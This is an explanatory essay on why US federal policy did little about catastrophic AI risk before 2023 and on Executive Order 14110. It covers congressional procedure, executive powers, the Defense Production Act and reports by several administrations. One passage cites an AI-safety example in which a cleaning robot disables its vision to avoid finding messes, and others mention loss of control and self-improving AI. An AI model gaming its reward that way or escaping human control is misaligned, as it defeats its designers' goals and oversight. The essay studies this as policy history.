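# Congress, Executive Order 14110 and US Policy on Catastrophic AI Risk in 2023

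## How federal AI policy is made, and two explanations for its absence

Federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States comes from Congress, which passes laws, and from the president, who directs the agencies that carry them out. In 2023, almost all federal policy on AI's catastrophic risks came from the president. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests. These requirements were binding under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defense. Congress spent much of 2023 on AI, through hearings, private forums and many draft bills, but passed no law on its catastrophic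 risks.

Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, whether because people misuse AI or because they lose control of it. The concern is mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Warnings about such risks predate ChatGPT. If the DPA, a 1950 law, was enough to impose reporting duties in 2023, an earlier president could in principle have tried something similar, though companies would have had less to report, and an earlier Congress could have written a law for the purpose. One common explanation for why neither happened is that Congress was deadlocked. Another is that officials did not believe in the danger. Either could explain the absence of a law, so this section starts with how policy is made and what evidence a blocked bill or an unused power would leave.

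### How a bill becomes law, and where it can stop

Suppose that in early 2023 a senator writes a bill to create a federal AI office and to forbid any company from releasing a frontier model without that office's permission. Policymakers call this kind of rule licensing. Introducing the bill takes little effort, because any member of Congress can do it and nonpartisan lawyers on the congressional staff help with the wording.

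The bill then goes to committee. The Senate nearly always refers it to the one committee whose subject predominates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's research staff. In the House, the Speaker refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, and each may work only on its part. This is awkward for an AI licensing bill, which touches commerce, science and national security. The *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed AI licensing, described committees "jockeying for position" over AI that fall.

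Each committee receives far more bills than it can study, and its chair decides which ones get a hearing or a markup. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold one unless they expect the bill to pass. So the licensing bill can die without anyone voting against it if a chair never schedules it.

If the committee approves the bill, it joins a calendar of bills eligible for the floor, many of which never reach it. In the House, the majority party's leaders control the schedule. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that requires the support of two-thirds of those voting, or have the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of thirteen seats, write special terms for the debate. A bill debated on those terms needs only a simple majority to pass.

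Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on one. Opponents can therefore filibuster, which means prolonging debate or threatening to. Ending debate requires a cloture vote, which usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. The Democratic caucus had 51 in 2023, so the licensing bill needed at least nine Republicans even if the whole caucus supported it. Cloture also takes time, because the vote comes two session days after a motion signed by 16 senators is filed, and up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. The majority leader may have to go through a similar process twice, once to bring the bill up and again to finish it. Unanimous consent avoids these steps, but any senator can withhold it, and telling the leader of an objection in advance is called a hold. A leader with nominations and spending bills waiting has good reason to pass over a bill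 that might fail.

The House, which Republicans controlled in 2023, then has to pass identical text. The chambers can trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to write a compromise, and either chamber can abandon the bill. The president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress, or the sponsor has to start again. Even after the bill became law, the new AI office would have no staff until Congress also funded it.

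Members of Congress can get around much of this by attaching unrelated measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual law that sets policy for the armed forces. They use the NDAA because it is so likely to pass. By fiscal year 2025, Congress had enacted one for 64 years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Thornberry (2021), a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee, wrote that the streak attracts issues that "cannot, or at least do not, pass Congress on their own." A tech lobbyist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025) called that year's bill "the last train leaving the station" for members with AI bills.

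Room in the NDAA is limited, though. Other House committees can claim jurisdiction over a provision, and the negotiators who merge the two chambers' versions can drop it. The AI provisions that do get through tend to concern the Pentagon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen in the act for fiscal 2026, and the ones they examine in detail govern how the Defense Department itself buys, tests and uses AI. A licensing rule for private developers would be much harder to include. For the years before 2023, the NDAA matters mainly because it gave a member worried about catastrophic risk a way to seek a modest measure, such as a study or a commission, without having to pass a separate bill.

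### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order can have the force of law only if its authority comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress. On domestic matters, presidents seldom rely on the Constitution alone and usually use a power that an earlier Congress delegated. Richards's example is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which President Donald Trump invoked in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. An old delegation can cover subjects that Congress did not have in mind when it passed the act, such as pandemic meat supplies or AI, if its wording is broad enough.

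The courts as well as Congress limit what a president can do alone. In 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck down the order in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither a statute nor the Constitution supported it. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion is still the usual guide to presidential power. It says that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and least when Congress has ruled it out. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," where authority is uncertain. Before 2023 Congress had neither authorized nor forbidden federal control of frontier models as such, so a president who wanted to act had to find an existing statute that applied or accept considerable legal risk.

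A president can also ask companies to promise that they will test their models or share information about dangers. Such a promise needs no statute, but the government can do little to enforce it if a company breaks it.

The imagined licensing bill would exceed these powers. A president could tell an existing agency to study frontier models or write testing guidelines. Forbidding a company to release a model would require statutory authority, because agencies have only the powers that statutes give them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies*. Presidents can still create agencies. In 2002 the political scientists William Howell and David Lewis reported that presidents had created over half of all federal administrative agencies established since the Second World War on their own, by executive order and similar means. But a president's new agency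 can use only the powers the executive branch already has. A 2018 Congressional Research Service paper of the same title adds that even the executive branch accepts that a president generally cannot create an office headed by a principal officer, the rank that needs Senate confirmation.

Money is a second limit on executive orders. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) explains that under the Constitution no money can leave the Treasury without a law, so an order that gives an agency new work must use funds Congress has already provided. An order also does not bind the next president, so lasting rules for frontier models required legislation from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one labor policy that Bill Clinton reversed in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed in February 2001 and Barack Obama reversed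 again in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

### Gridlock, disbelief and inattention

Gridlock is the failure of Congress to pass a law on a matter that many of its members want to legislate on. The standard measure, from Sarah Binder's *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), takes that wish to legislate into account. For each Congress, Binder listed the legislative issues discussed in at least four *New York Times* editorials, then calculated the share on which Congress and the president had not acted by the end of that Congress. That share reached 71 percent in 2011–12, tying 1999–2000 for the highest since the series began in 1947.

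The score excludes issues that nobody raises, because they were never on the agenda. Binder also found that issues with a single editorial failed more often (about 54 percent) than those with five or more (about 43 percent), and suggested that the minor issues had few champions or critics in Congress. A bill that interests nobody but its sponsor can fail without any deadlock. One or two failed AI bills would therefore be weak evidence of gridlock, and a lack of AI bills would be even weaker evidence.

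Political scientists disagree about what causes the deadlock. Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), argues that a bill's fate depends on the member whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, so gridlock is normal even when one party controls both branches. For the licensing bill, that member is the sixtieth senator. Binder puts more weight on the parties and on the distance between the chambers. In the estimates accompanying Brookings' *Going Nowhere* (2000), a wide rather than narrow policy gap between House and Senate raised gridlock by 13 percent, while divided government raised it by 8 percent and a greater threat of filibusters by 6 percent. Both explanations suggest that an ambitious bill was unlikely to pass in 2023, when Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House.

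Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, think this picture is too gloomy. They find that recent Congresses have passed as many pages of law as those of the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in large packages and mostly with votes from both parties. But in their data, only 152 of the 312 priorities that majority leaders set between 1985 and 2024 became law. If party leaders fail on about half of their own priorities, deadlock could plausibly stop an AI bill too.

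Gridlock is a less plausible explanation for inaction in an emergency. Binder found that eight of the 35 major issues of 2001–02 arose from the attacks of September 11, and that Congress and the president acted on all eight. Curry and Lee describe the $2.2 trillion pandemic relief act, which passed in March 2020, the same month the Senate's Republican leader made his first proposal. Congress can move fast when nearly everyone in it sees an immediate threat. So anyone who blames gridlock for inaction on a risk of mass death also has to explain why members did not treat it as an emergency. If the answer is that they thought the risk was remote, that is already a large part of the rival explanation.

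That rival explanation covers two different states of mind. Disbelief means that officials considered catastrophic AI risk and judged it unreal or too remote to act on. Inattention means that they had hardly considered it, and so had neither accepted nor rejected it. For the years before 2023, the explanations lead to these predictions:

| Evidence from before 2023 | Gridlock | Disbelief | Inattention |
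|---|---|---|---|
| Bills on catastrophic AI risk | Members introduced them and opponents blocked them | Few | Few |
| The president's own powers | Presidents who wanted action used them | Unused for this purpose | Unused for this purpose |
| AI laws on other subjects | No firm prediction | Congress passed some | Congress passed some |
| Hearings, reports and speeches | Sponsors pressed for action and met resistance | Officials discussed the risk and gave reasons to set it aside | Officials barely mentioned the risk |

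The first row is the most useful. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and members often do it to stake out a position. If many of them had wanted a law on catastrophic AI risk, at least some should have introduced a bill or an NDAA amendment. Deadlock could still, in theory, explain the lack of bills, since members may not bother to write ones they expect to fail.

The second row matters because a president can act without 60 Senate votes, so gridlock in Congress cannot by itself explain why a president left an available power unused. A lack of legal authority could explain some inaction, so steps that plainly needed no new authority, such as ordering a study or asking companies for promises, are a better test. AI laws on other subjects are weaker evidence. They would show that Congress could pass an AI bill, but the parties could still have been deadlocked over catastrophic risk.

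None of the first three rows can distinguish disbelief from inattention. That requires evidence of what officials knew about the risk and what they said about it. If officials disbelieved it, there should be records of someone raising the risk in testimony or a report, and of an official answering that it is science fiction or decades away. Inattention should leave very little record, but an official who had privately dismissed the idea might also have said nothing. R Street wrote in fall 2023 that AI had been "barely on Washington's radar screen" a year before. That suggests inattention, but it is an outside group's remark about AI in general.

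How officials changed their minds could also help show which explanation is right. People who had never considered a risk may move quickly once somebody explains it to them, while people who had rejected it should want new evidence first. ChatGPT both drew attention to AI and was itself evidence of how capable AI had become, so a sudden change of policy in 2023 would fit either explanation. The reasons officials gave for the change would be better evidence than its speed. The answer may also differ between institutions. A White House science office could have read the warnings and set them aside when most members of Congress had never come across them.

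## What Congress enacted on AI and global catastrophe before 2023

Congress was not too deadlocked to legislate on AI at all before 2023, since it passed 22 laws that at least mention AI from 2016 to 2022. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts the US total for 2016 to 2023 at 23, with only one from 2023. That total was the highest of the 128 countries covered, ahead of Portugal with 15 and Belgium with 12.

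Congress enacted one AI law in 2017 and three a year from 2018 to 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). It enacted nine in 2022, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023).

Researchers compiled the count by searching the title and text of each law for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which picks up some laws that have little to do with AI. One of the 23 is a spending act for 2019 that mentions AI mainly to encourage agencies to think about workforce training, and Stanford HAI rates its relevance to AI as low. The count also includes each law only once, however many AI provisions it contains. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025), which republishes the figures, warns that this undercounts large bills such as the NDAA. The total is therefore a poor measure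 of how much Congress did about AI, but it does show that Congress could pass something on the subject.

Only a small share of AI bills became law. In 2021, members proposed 134 and Congress enacted three, or about 2 percent. In 2022, members proposed 88 and Congress enacted nine, or about 10 percent. In 2023, members proposed 181 and Congress enacted one. These low shares aren't much evidence of a special problem with AI, because Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills introduced on any subject. Comparing the years is also a bit misleading, because each Congress enacts many of its laws near the end of its two years, which favored 2022 over 2021 and 2023.

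### What the AI laws did

Congress used most of these laws to study AI, pay for research on it, or help federal agencies buy and use it.

The first important provision created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, proposed the commission in March 2018, and Congress included it in the NDAA that became law that August. Its 15 members, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, were to advise on what the United States needed to do about AI for national security. Congress asked them to consider some risks, including the chance that military uses of AI could escalate conflicts. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. That recommendation concerned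 a catastrophe caused by a military's own systems rather than a company's model. The commission's main message was that the United States could lose its lead to China and should spend far more on AI.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the largest of the AI laws, passed as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2021. President Trump vetoed that NDAA for reasons unrelated to AI, and two-thirds of each chamber voted to override the veto, a larger majority than the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. The act's contents, as listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, are mostly about coordination and research. Congress set up a national AI office, an interagency committee, an outside advisory committee, a network of research institutes, a task force on shared research computing and programs at several science agencies. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology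 to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. None of the act's headings concerns catastrophic risk.

Congress passed two smaller laws the same winter. The IOGAN Act directed the National Science Foundation to support research on deepfakes, and the AI in Government Act, part of a year-end spending law, set up a center to help agencies adopt AI. Bertelsmann Foundation's *Which Countries are Regulating AI?* names three important AI laws from the two Congresses of 2019 to 2022: the Initiative Act, the AI in Government Act and the AI Training Act. None of the three regulates companies that develop AI.

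The AI Training Act became law in October 2022. It requires the White House budget office to train federal procurement staff on what AI can do and what its risks are. The risks it specifies are discrimination and harm to privacy. The Advancing American AI Act followed in December, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2023. It requires agencies to keep inventories of their uses of AI, and the budget office to issue guidance that protects privacy and civil rights.

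Of these six measures, three passed inside an NDAA, one passed inside a spending law, and only the IOGAN Act and the AI Training Act passed on their own. This fits the view that Congress legislates through large packages, and means floor time was not much of an obstacle for a modest AI provision with a committed sponsor.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The law in which Congress came closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk does not mention AI in its definitions. It began as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced on June 23, 2022. They were the senior members of their parties on the Senate Homeland Security committee and had worked together on both of that year's AI acts. Their bill would have required the president to assess every kind of risk that could devastate civilization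 worldwide and to plan for how Americans would survive such a disaster.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs explained its reasons in a report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The report covers weapons of mass destruction, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and mentions AI in one sentence, as a "potential emerging risk" if people abuse it. The committee took this from a report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish nonprofit. It also cited the National Intelligence Council, which had written in 2021 that new technology can both reduce and create existential risk. The committee described catastrophic events in general as unlikely but worth preparing for.

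The two senators went slightly further in public. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' press release *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* lists "AI systems gone awry" first among events for which the government was not ready. Portman, whose main example was the COVID-19 pandemic, also warned of "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence." These phrases are vague, but they suggest accidents or loss of control as well as deliberate misuse. At least two senators had therefore publicly raised the possibility of an AI catastrophe several months before ChatGPT was released.

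The bill met little visible resistance. The committee approved it by voice vote on August 3, with six Democrats and four Republicans present. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, found that it contained no mandates on the private sector. Congress included a revised version in the NDAA for fiscal 2023, which President Biden signed on December 23, exactly six months after Portman and Peters introduced the bill.

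Negotiators changed the bill before it became law. The table compares the committee-approved version, from the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), with the current law in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*.

| | Committee's bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the assessment | The president, with a new interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
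| Role of the intelligence agencies | The Director of National Intelligence sits on the committee, and the report reviews intelligence collection and early warning | The director is not among the officials listed, and the review is gone |
| Definition of global catastrophic risk | Events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilization | Events that could "significantly harm or set back" civilization |
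| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Report on keeping the government running after a catastrophe | Required | Dropped |
| How often the assessment recurs | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| Technological threats | "Intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies | Same wording |

The most important change is probably the shift of responsibility from the White House to the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster-relief agency, FEMA. FEMA has experience with hurricanes and floods, but assessing AI risk depends on knowing what a few companies and foreign governments are building, so it was odd to drop the review of intelligence and early warning at the same time. The narrower definition of catastrophic risk matters less, because the law also requires the assessment to cover existential risk, which it defines separately as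 the potential for human extinction. It is unclear from the two texts who wanted these changes, which might reflect some resistance to the original plan or just a preference for giving the work to an existing department.

Much of the text in both versions is about what happens after a catastrophe. The law requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs when several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, and a national exercise to test that strategy. The assessment can include recommendations for legislation, but Congress asked for ones that would improve how the government assesses these risks, and did not ask whether to restrict the technologies that might cause them.

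### What became of the assessment

The law set a deadline of December 23, 2023 for the assessment. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA assigned it to a research center that the RAND Corporation runs for the department. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke 2024), dated November 13, 2024, reports that the assessment was published two weeks earlier. That makes it about ten months late. Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 a year before the assessment was published.

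Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined six threats in the finished assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. Congress had listed five by name: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and climate change. The sixth was AI, which Congress had covered only through the phrase about emerging technologies. They concluded that AI could amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also thought it could destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, and might lead to "human disempowerment."

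Congress had asked for separate estimates of how likely each threat was, where these were feasible and credible. Willis and colleagues reported that the largest kind of supervolcanic eruption happens about once every 15,000 years. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and gave no number, because they found little evidence or rigorous modeling to base one on. They listed possible ways to reduce the risk, including pausing AI development until safety protocols exist, human oversight of high-risk decisions, and the ability to roll back a system that goes wrong. But their recommendations to the government were general, such as more research, planning and international dialogue. The assessment does not necessarily represent the department's own view.

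Judging the law only by this document would be unfair, since Congress could not have known in 2022 how quickly AI would become a policy issue. Still, the plan to assess the risk only once a decade suggests that members did not expect trouble from AI within a few years.

### Other bills and hearings

Congress was paying increasing attention to AI in general before 2023. Stanford HAI, using Bloomberg Government data, reported that mentions of AI in legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports rose from 17 in 2015–16 to 149 in 2017–18 and 506 in 2019–20, with another 295 in 2021 alone. The R Street Institute's remark that Washington had barely noticed AI before 2023 is therefore too strong as a description of Congress. Still, the number of mentions is a poor measure of how closely Congress examined the subject. The appropriations committees, which write the spending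 bills, have mentioned AI in their reports more than any other committee in either chamber since 2001, so a good part of the interest was probably in budgets.

On November 30, 2016, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence," which his office billed as the first congressional hearing on AI. One witness was Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, then a year-old nonprofit founded partly out of concern for the safety of advanced AI. The hearing gave the Senate an early chance to consider the larger dangers of AI, but it did not lead to a law on them.

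A year later, in December 2017, Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative John Delaney introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act. It included a definition of artificial general intelligence, meaning a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the whole range of thought, so the sponsors had evidently come across the idea behind many of the warnings. But the bill would have created only an advisory committee, whose assigned topics were mainly things like competitiveness, jobs, education and bias. The bill never got out of committee.

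Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a bill with binding rules on AI, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, in 2019 and again in 2022. It would have required large companies to assess their automated decision systems for problems such as bias, and the Federal Trade Commission would have written and enforced the rules. Congress did not pass either version.

No comparable bill on catastrophic AI risk seems to have come before Congress in those years. It is hard to be certain, because members proposed 222 AI bills in 2021 and 2022 alone, and Stanford sorts laws into categories such as defense, health and commerce, with none for catastrophic risk. One of the 222 might contain a forgotten provision on the subject, but if so, it had no apparent influence.

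### Could a binding rule have passed?

Someone who blames gridlock can fairly reply that most of these laws ordered studies, which are easy to pass because they cost little and no company has a reason to lobby against them. IDDP's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023), from an institute at George Washington University, describes Congress's long habit of ordering agencies to form task forces and write reports, often when the president could have set up the task forces without Congress. A voice vote for an assessment therefore shows very little about whether the same senators would have voted to license frontier models, or even to make developers report on them.

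That reply is correct, and the failure of a privacy bill supports it. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national data privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have imposed significant obligations on technology companies, including requiring large ones to assess the harms of their algorithms. It never reached the House floor. Since a privacy bill with that much committee support failed, an AI licensing bill would very likely have failed in the same Congress.

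But there is also plenty of evidence that members wanted a privacy law. The bill had sponsors from both parties, a markup, a recorded vote and public arguments over its terms, including whether it should override state laws. There is no similar evidence from before 2023 that members wanted a law on catastrophic AI risk.

Some members may have wanted binding rules but seen no point in proposing them. This is hard to rule out, since an unwritten bill leaves no record, but the Algorithmic Accountability Act is evidence against it. Its sponsors introduced it twice despite having little prospect of 60 votes in the Senate, presumably to draw attention to biased algorithms and have a text ready. A member worried about AI catastrophe could have done the same with about as much effort. However, civil rights groups had been campaigning on algorithmic bias for years, while few organizations were asking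 Congress for binding rules against AI catastrophe. That lack of demand, rather than a deadlock, would help explain why nobody wrote such a bill.

The work of Portman and Peters supports the same conclusion. They wanted the government to examine catastrophic risks, including those from AI, and they got most of what they asked for within six months. Any other member could have sought a more specific study in the same way, perhaps of frontier models alone. Portman, who had also helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, retired in January 2023. Congress therefore lost one of the few members with a record on both AI and global catastrophe just as interest in the subject rose sharply.

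## What presidents did about AI before 2023

Presidents could order studies and make requests of companies without a vote in Congress, so gridlock there can't directly explain why the three presidents in office from 2016 to 2022 did so little about catastrophic AI risk. Their administrations did write a good deal about AI, and some of it shows how officials thought about the risk.

### The Obama White House considers superintelligence

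In May 2016 the Obama administration set up an interagency group on AI, whose members included the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency. White House staff held five public workshops and received 161 written comments. That October the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published the group's findings in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

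The council warned that people might ask a sufficiently intelligent AI to design a better one, which could design a better one still, until machines were beyond human understanding and control. At worst, it said, humans could go extinct. But it judged that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy."

Its main reason was that general AI, its term for artificial general intelligence, was at least decades away. Researchers had made little progress toward it by broadening specialized systems, and the field had a long history of overoptimistic forecasts. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within 10 years, but it took 40.

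The council's own sources did not settle the question, though. In the cover letter, Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer called it very unlikely that machines would match people broadly within 20 years. But the council also cited a survey of AI researchers in which half of the respondents thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, then 24 years away. It called those predictions highly uncertain, citing a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That caution is fair, but it applies equally to a forecast of "at least decades."

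The council also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term ones. This argument has some merit, because in 2016 there was no frontier model of the modern kind to license or inspect. But it is weaker if general AI might arrive in 15 years, because the government would then want to know early which companies were getting close, and that knowledge is much more useful if the fears have some basis.

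The council recommended that the interagency group monitor AI progress and tell senior officials about milestones, including ones that might mean general AI was approaching. It also recommended that industry keep the government informed of its progress, including milestones that companies expected to reach soon. This was an early, voluntary version of the reporting that Biden required in 2023. The council warned that monitoring could become harder if competition made commercial labs more secretive.

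The council put off dealing with the risk rather than rejecting it. This was still disbelief, though mild, because the council thought it prudent to pay some attention to the possibility.

Inattention doesn't explain this episode well. Dario Amodei, who later cofounded the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the workshop on safety and control. The council quoted at length from a paper by Amodei and five colleagues about how an AI system can do harm while pursuing the goal its designers gave it. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes disables its vision so that it won't find any.

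Some of the people most worried about AI were pleased with the result. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more intelligent than people, called it "very promising." Hibbard's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), however, objected to a passage that likened AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard suspected that officials knew this was an underestimate but wanted to avoid alarming the public.

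### Trump's orders and the guidance to regulators

President Trump signed his main order on AI on February 11, 2019. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Trump directed agencies to make AI research a priority, open up federal data, train workers and reduce barriers to the use of AI. He also told six agencies, including the Defense and Energy Departments, to give AI priority on their high-performance computers where appropriate.

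In his order, Trump mostly addressed dangers to American technology. He asked for an action plan, within 120 days, to protect the country's advantage in AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations." He also wanted technical standards that would make AI systems less vulnerable to attack, and protection for privacy and civil liberties. The order does not mention catastrophic risk.

Trump also told the White House budget office to advise agencies within 180 days on how to regulate private companies' use of AI. The office published a draft in January 2020, about five months late. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) covered only "narrow" AI, which performs specialized tasks. Russell Vought, the office's acting director, excluded "strong" or "general" AI, which he described as more theoretical. His definition of it included systems that could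 improve their own general cognitive abilities to human level or beyond, so he or his staff evidently knew of the idea.

Officials were putting off the question of general AI more than dismissing it. They called it theoretical, but they did not argue that it was impossible or safe. Its exclusion from the memo may also tell us little about their beliefs, because a memo for agencies that regulate cars or medical devices was not an obvious place to discuss machines that did not exist.

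Vought's final guidance (2020), from November 17, still focused on narrow AI but dropped the sentence on general AI for reasons that are unclear. Vought told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI "to an impossibly high standard" and could end the country's lead. Before regulating, agencies were to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace, and they did not have to mitigate every foreseeable risk.

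In an appendix, Vought warned, much as a paper on AI safety might, that when people delegate decisions to AI, it may pursue its goals in ways they did not originally intend. He listed harms to privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, confidentiality, security and safety, but did not suggest that they might be catastrophic. For higher-risk systems, he proposed that agencies consider backup systems and ways to control a system's capabilities when it fails.

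Critics at the time wanted more attention to AI's harms in general. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the guidance reasoned and its scope reasonable, but expressed concern about its long-term effect on regulation. In December 2020 Trump signed another order, also not about frontier models, that set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to list those uses.

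### Biden's Blueprint and the NIST framework

In October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Biden administration's main statement on AI policy, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (OSTP, 2022). Its five principles cover safe and effective systems, discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a person instead of a machine. The announcement by Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, presented it as a way to protect the public's rights.

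None of the principles concerns catastrophic risk. The first comes closest, because it asks developers to test their systems before deployment, address unsafe outcomes beyond the intended use, and keep monitoring afterward. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Digital Policy Alert, 2022) adds that these measures could lead to a decision not to deploy a system at all. These are sensible precautions for a frontier model. OSTP therefore already had several of the ideas behind the 2023 testing rules, but was applying them to different harms.

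The Blueprint also had no legal force. OSTP itself described the document as non-binding and not US government policy, as the CHRO Association (2022) noted in *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*, a piece for human-resources executives. Officials could therefore choose whatever principles they liked without worrying about votes or lawsuits, and they did not make catastrophic risk one of them. Inattention explains this better than gridlock does, although officials may have considered the risk privately and decided that discrimination and privacy were more urgent.

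The *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a partial exception. It was not really a presidential initiative, because Congress directed NIST to write it. The agency published drafts in March and August 2022 and the final version on January 26, 2023, so most of the work came before ChatGPT.

NIST organized its advice around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. In the passage on setting priorities, it says that if a system presents catastrophic risks, developers should safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage those risks sufficiently. This advice is stronger than anything in the White House documents and treats catastrophic risk as a present concern.

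But NIST's advice is voluntary and mentions catastrophic risk only briefly. NIST did not say what would make a risk catastrophic, which tests might reveal one, or who would check a developer's conclusions. It was writing for every organization that builds or uses AI, and most of them will never face such a risk.

### The Defense Production Act as an available tool

A president needed legal authority to require reports from companies, though not to request them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, noted that Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Earlier presidents had the same act available, and Obama issued a general order in 2012 delegating its powers to cabinet secretaries.

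At least one expert had publicly suggested using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to learn about AI development. In April 2021, two and a half years before Biden's order, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published *A DPA for the 21st Century* by James Baker, a law professor and former judge. Baker (2021) argued that the act applied to AI and that policymakers should work out how to use it before a crisis. He drew attention to section 705, which lets the government survey industry and, if necessary, subpoena records.

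Baker wrote that the government could use this section to collect information on AI research and to forecast milestones and "pending breakout moments." He thought the section could be as important for AI as the act's better-known power to put government contracts first. Presidents could already use an established survey process to learn what AI companies were building, but the Commerce Department, which runs the surveys, had not published one on the US AI industry since 1994.

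Baker did not propose what Biden later ordered. Commerce usually sends out the surveys he described when another agency requests a study, whereas the 2023 order created continuing duties for developers of the largest models. He left open whether, and how far, the government should inquire into private AI companies. He also focused mostly on supply chains and a possible breakthrough by a rival country, rather than on people losing control of an American company's model.

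The legal authority was also not entirely clear. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the Defense Production Act in 1992, he warned that section 705 could intrude inappropriately on private business in peacetime. Baker considered the section clearly written and strong, but expected litigation if the government used the act on AI companies outside the traditional defense industry. Companies might claim that the government had stretched the meaning of "national defense" or violated their right to free speech. Some of this uncertainty remains. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the act's reach over an AI developer depends on what the government demands.

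Baker also noted that lawyers and policymakers new to the act might not realize how much it covered. An official could have believed in the risk without knowing that the act gave the power to require reports. This seems a plausible reason why nobody required them, but it doesn't explain well why nobody asked for them, since asking took no legal power.

### Was there anything to regulate?

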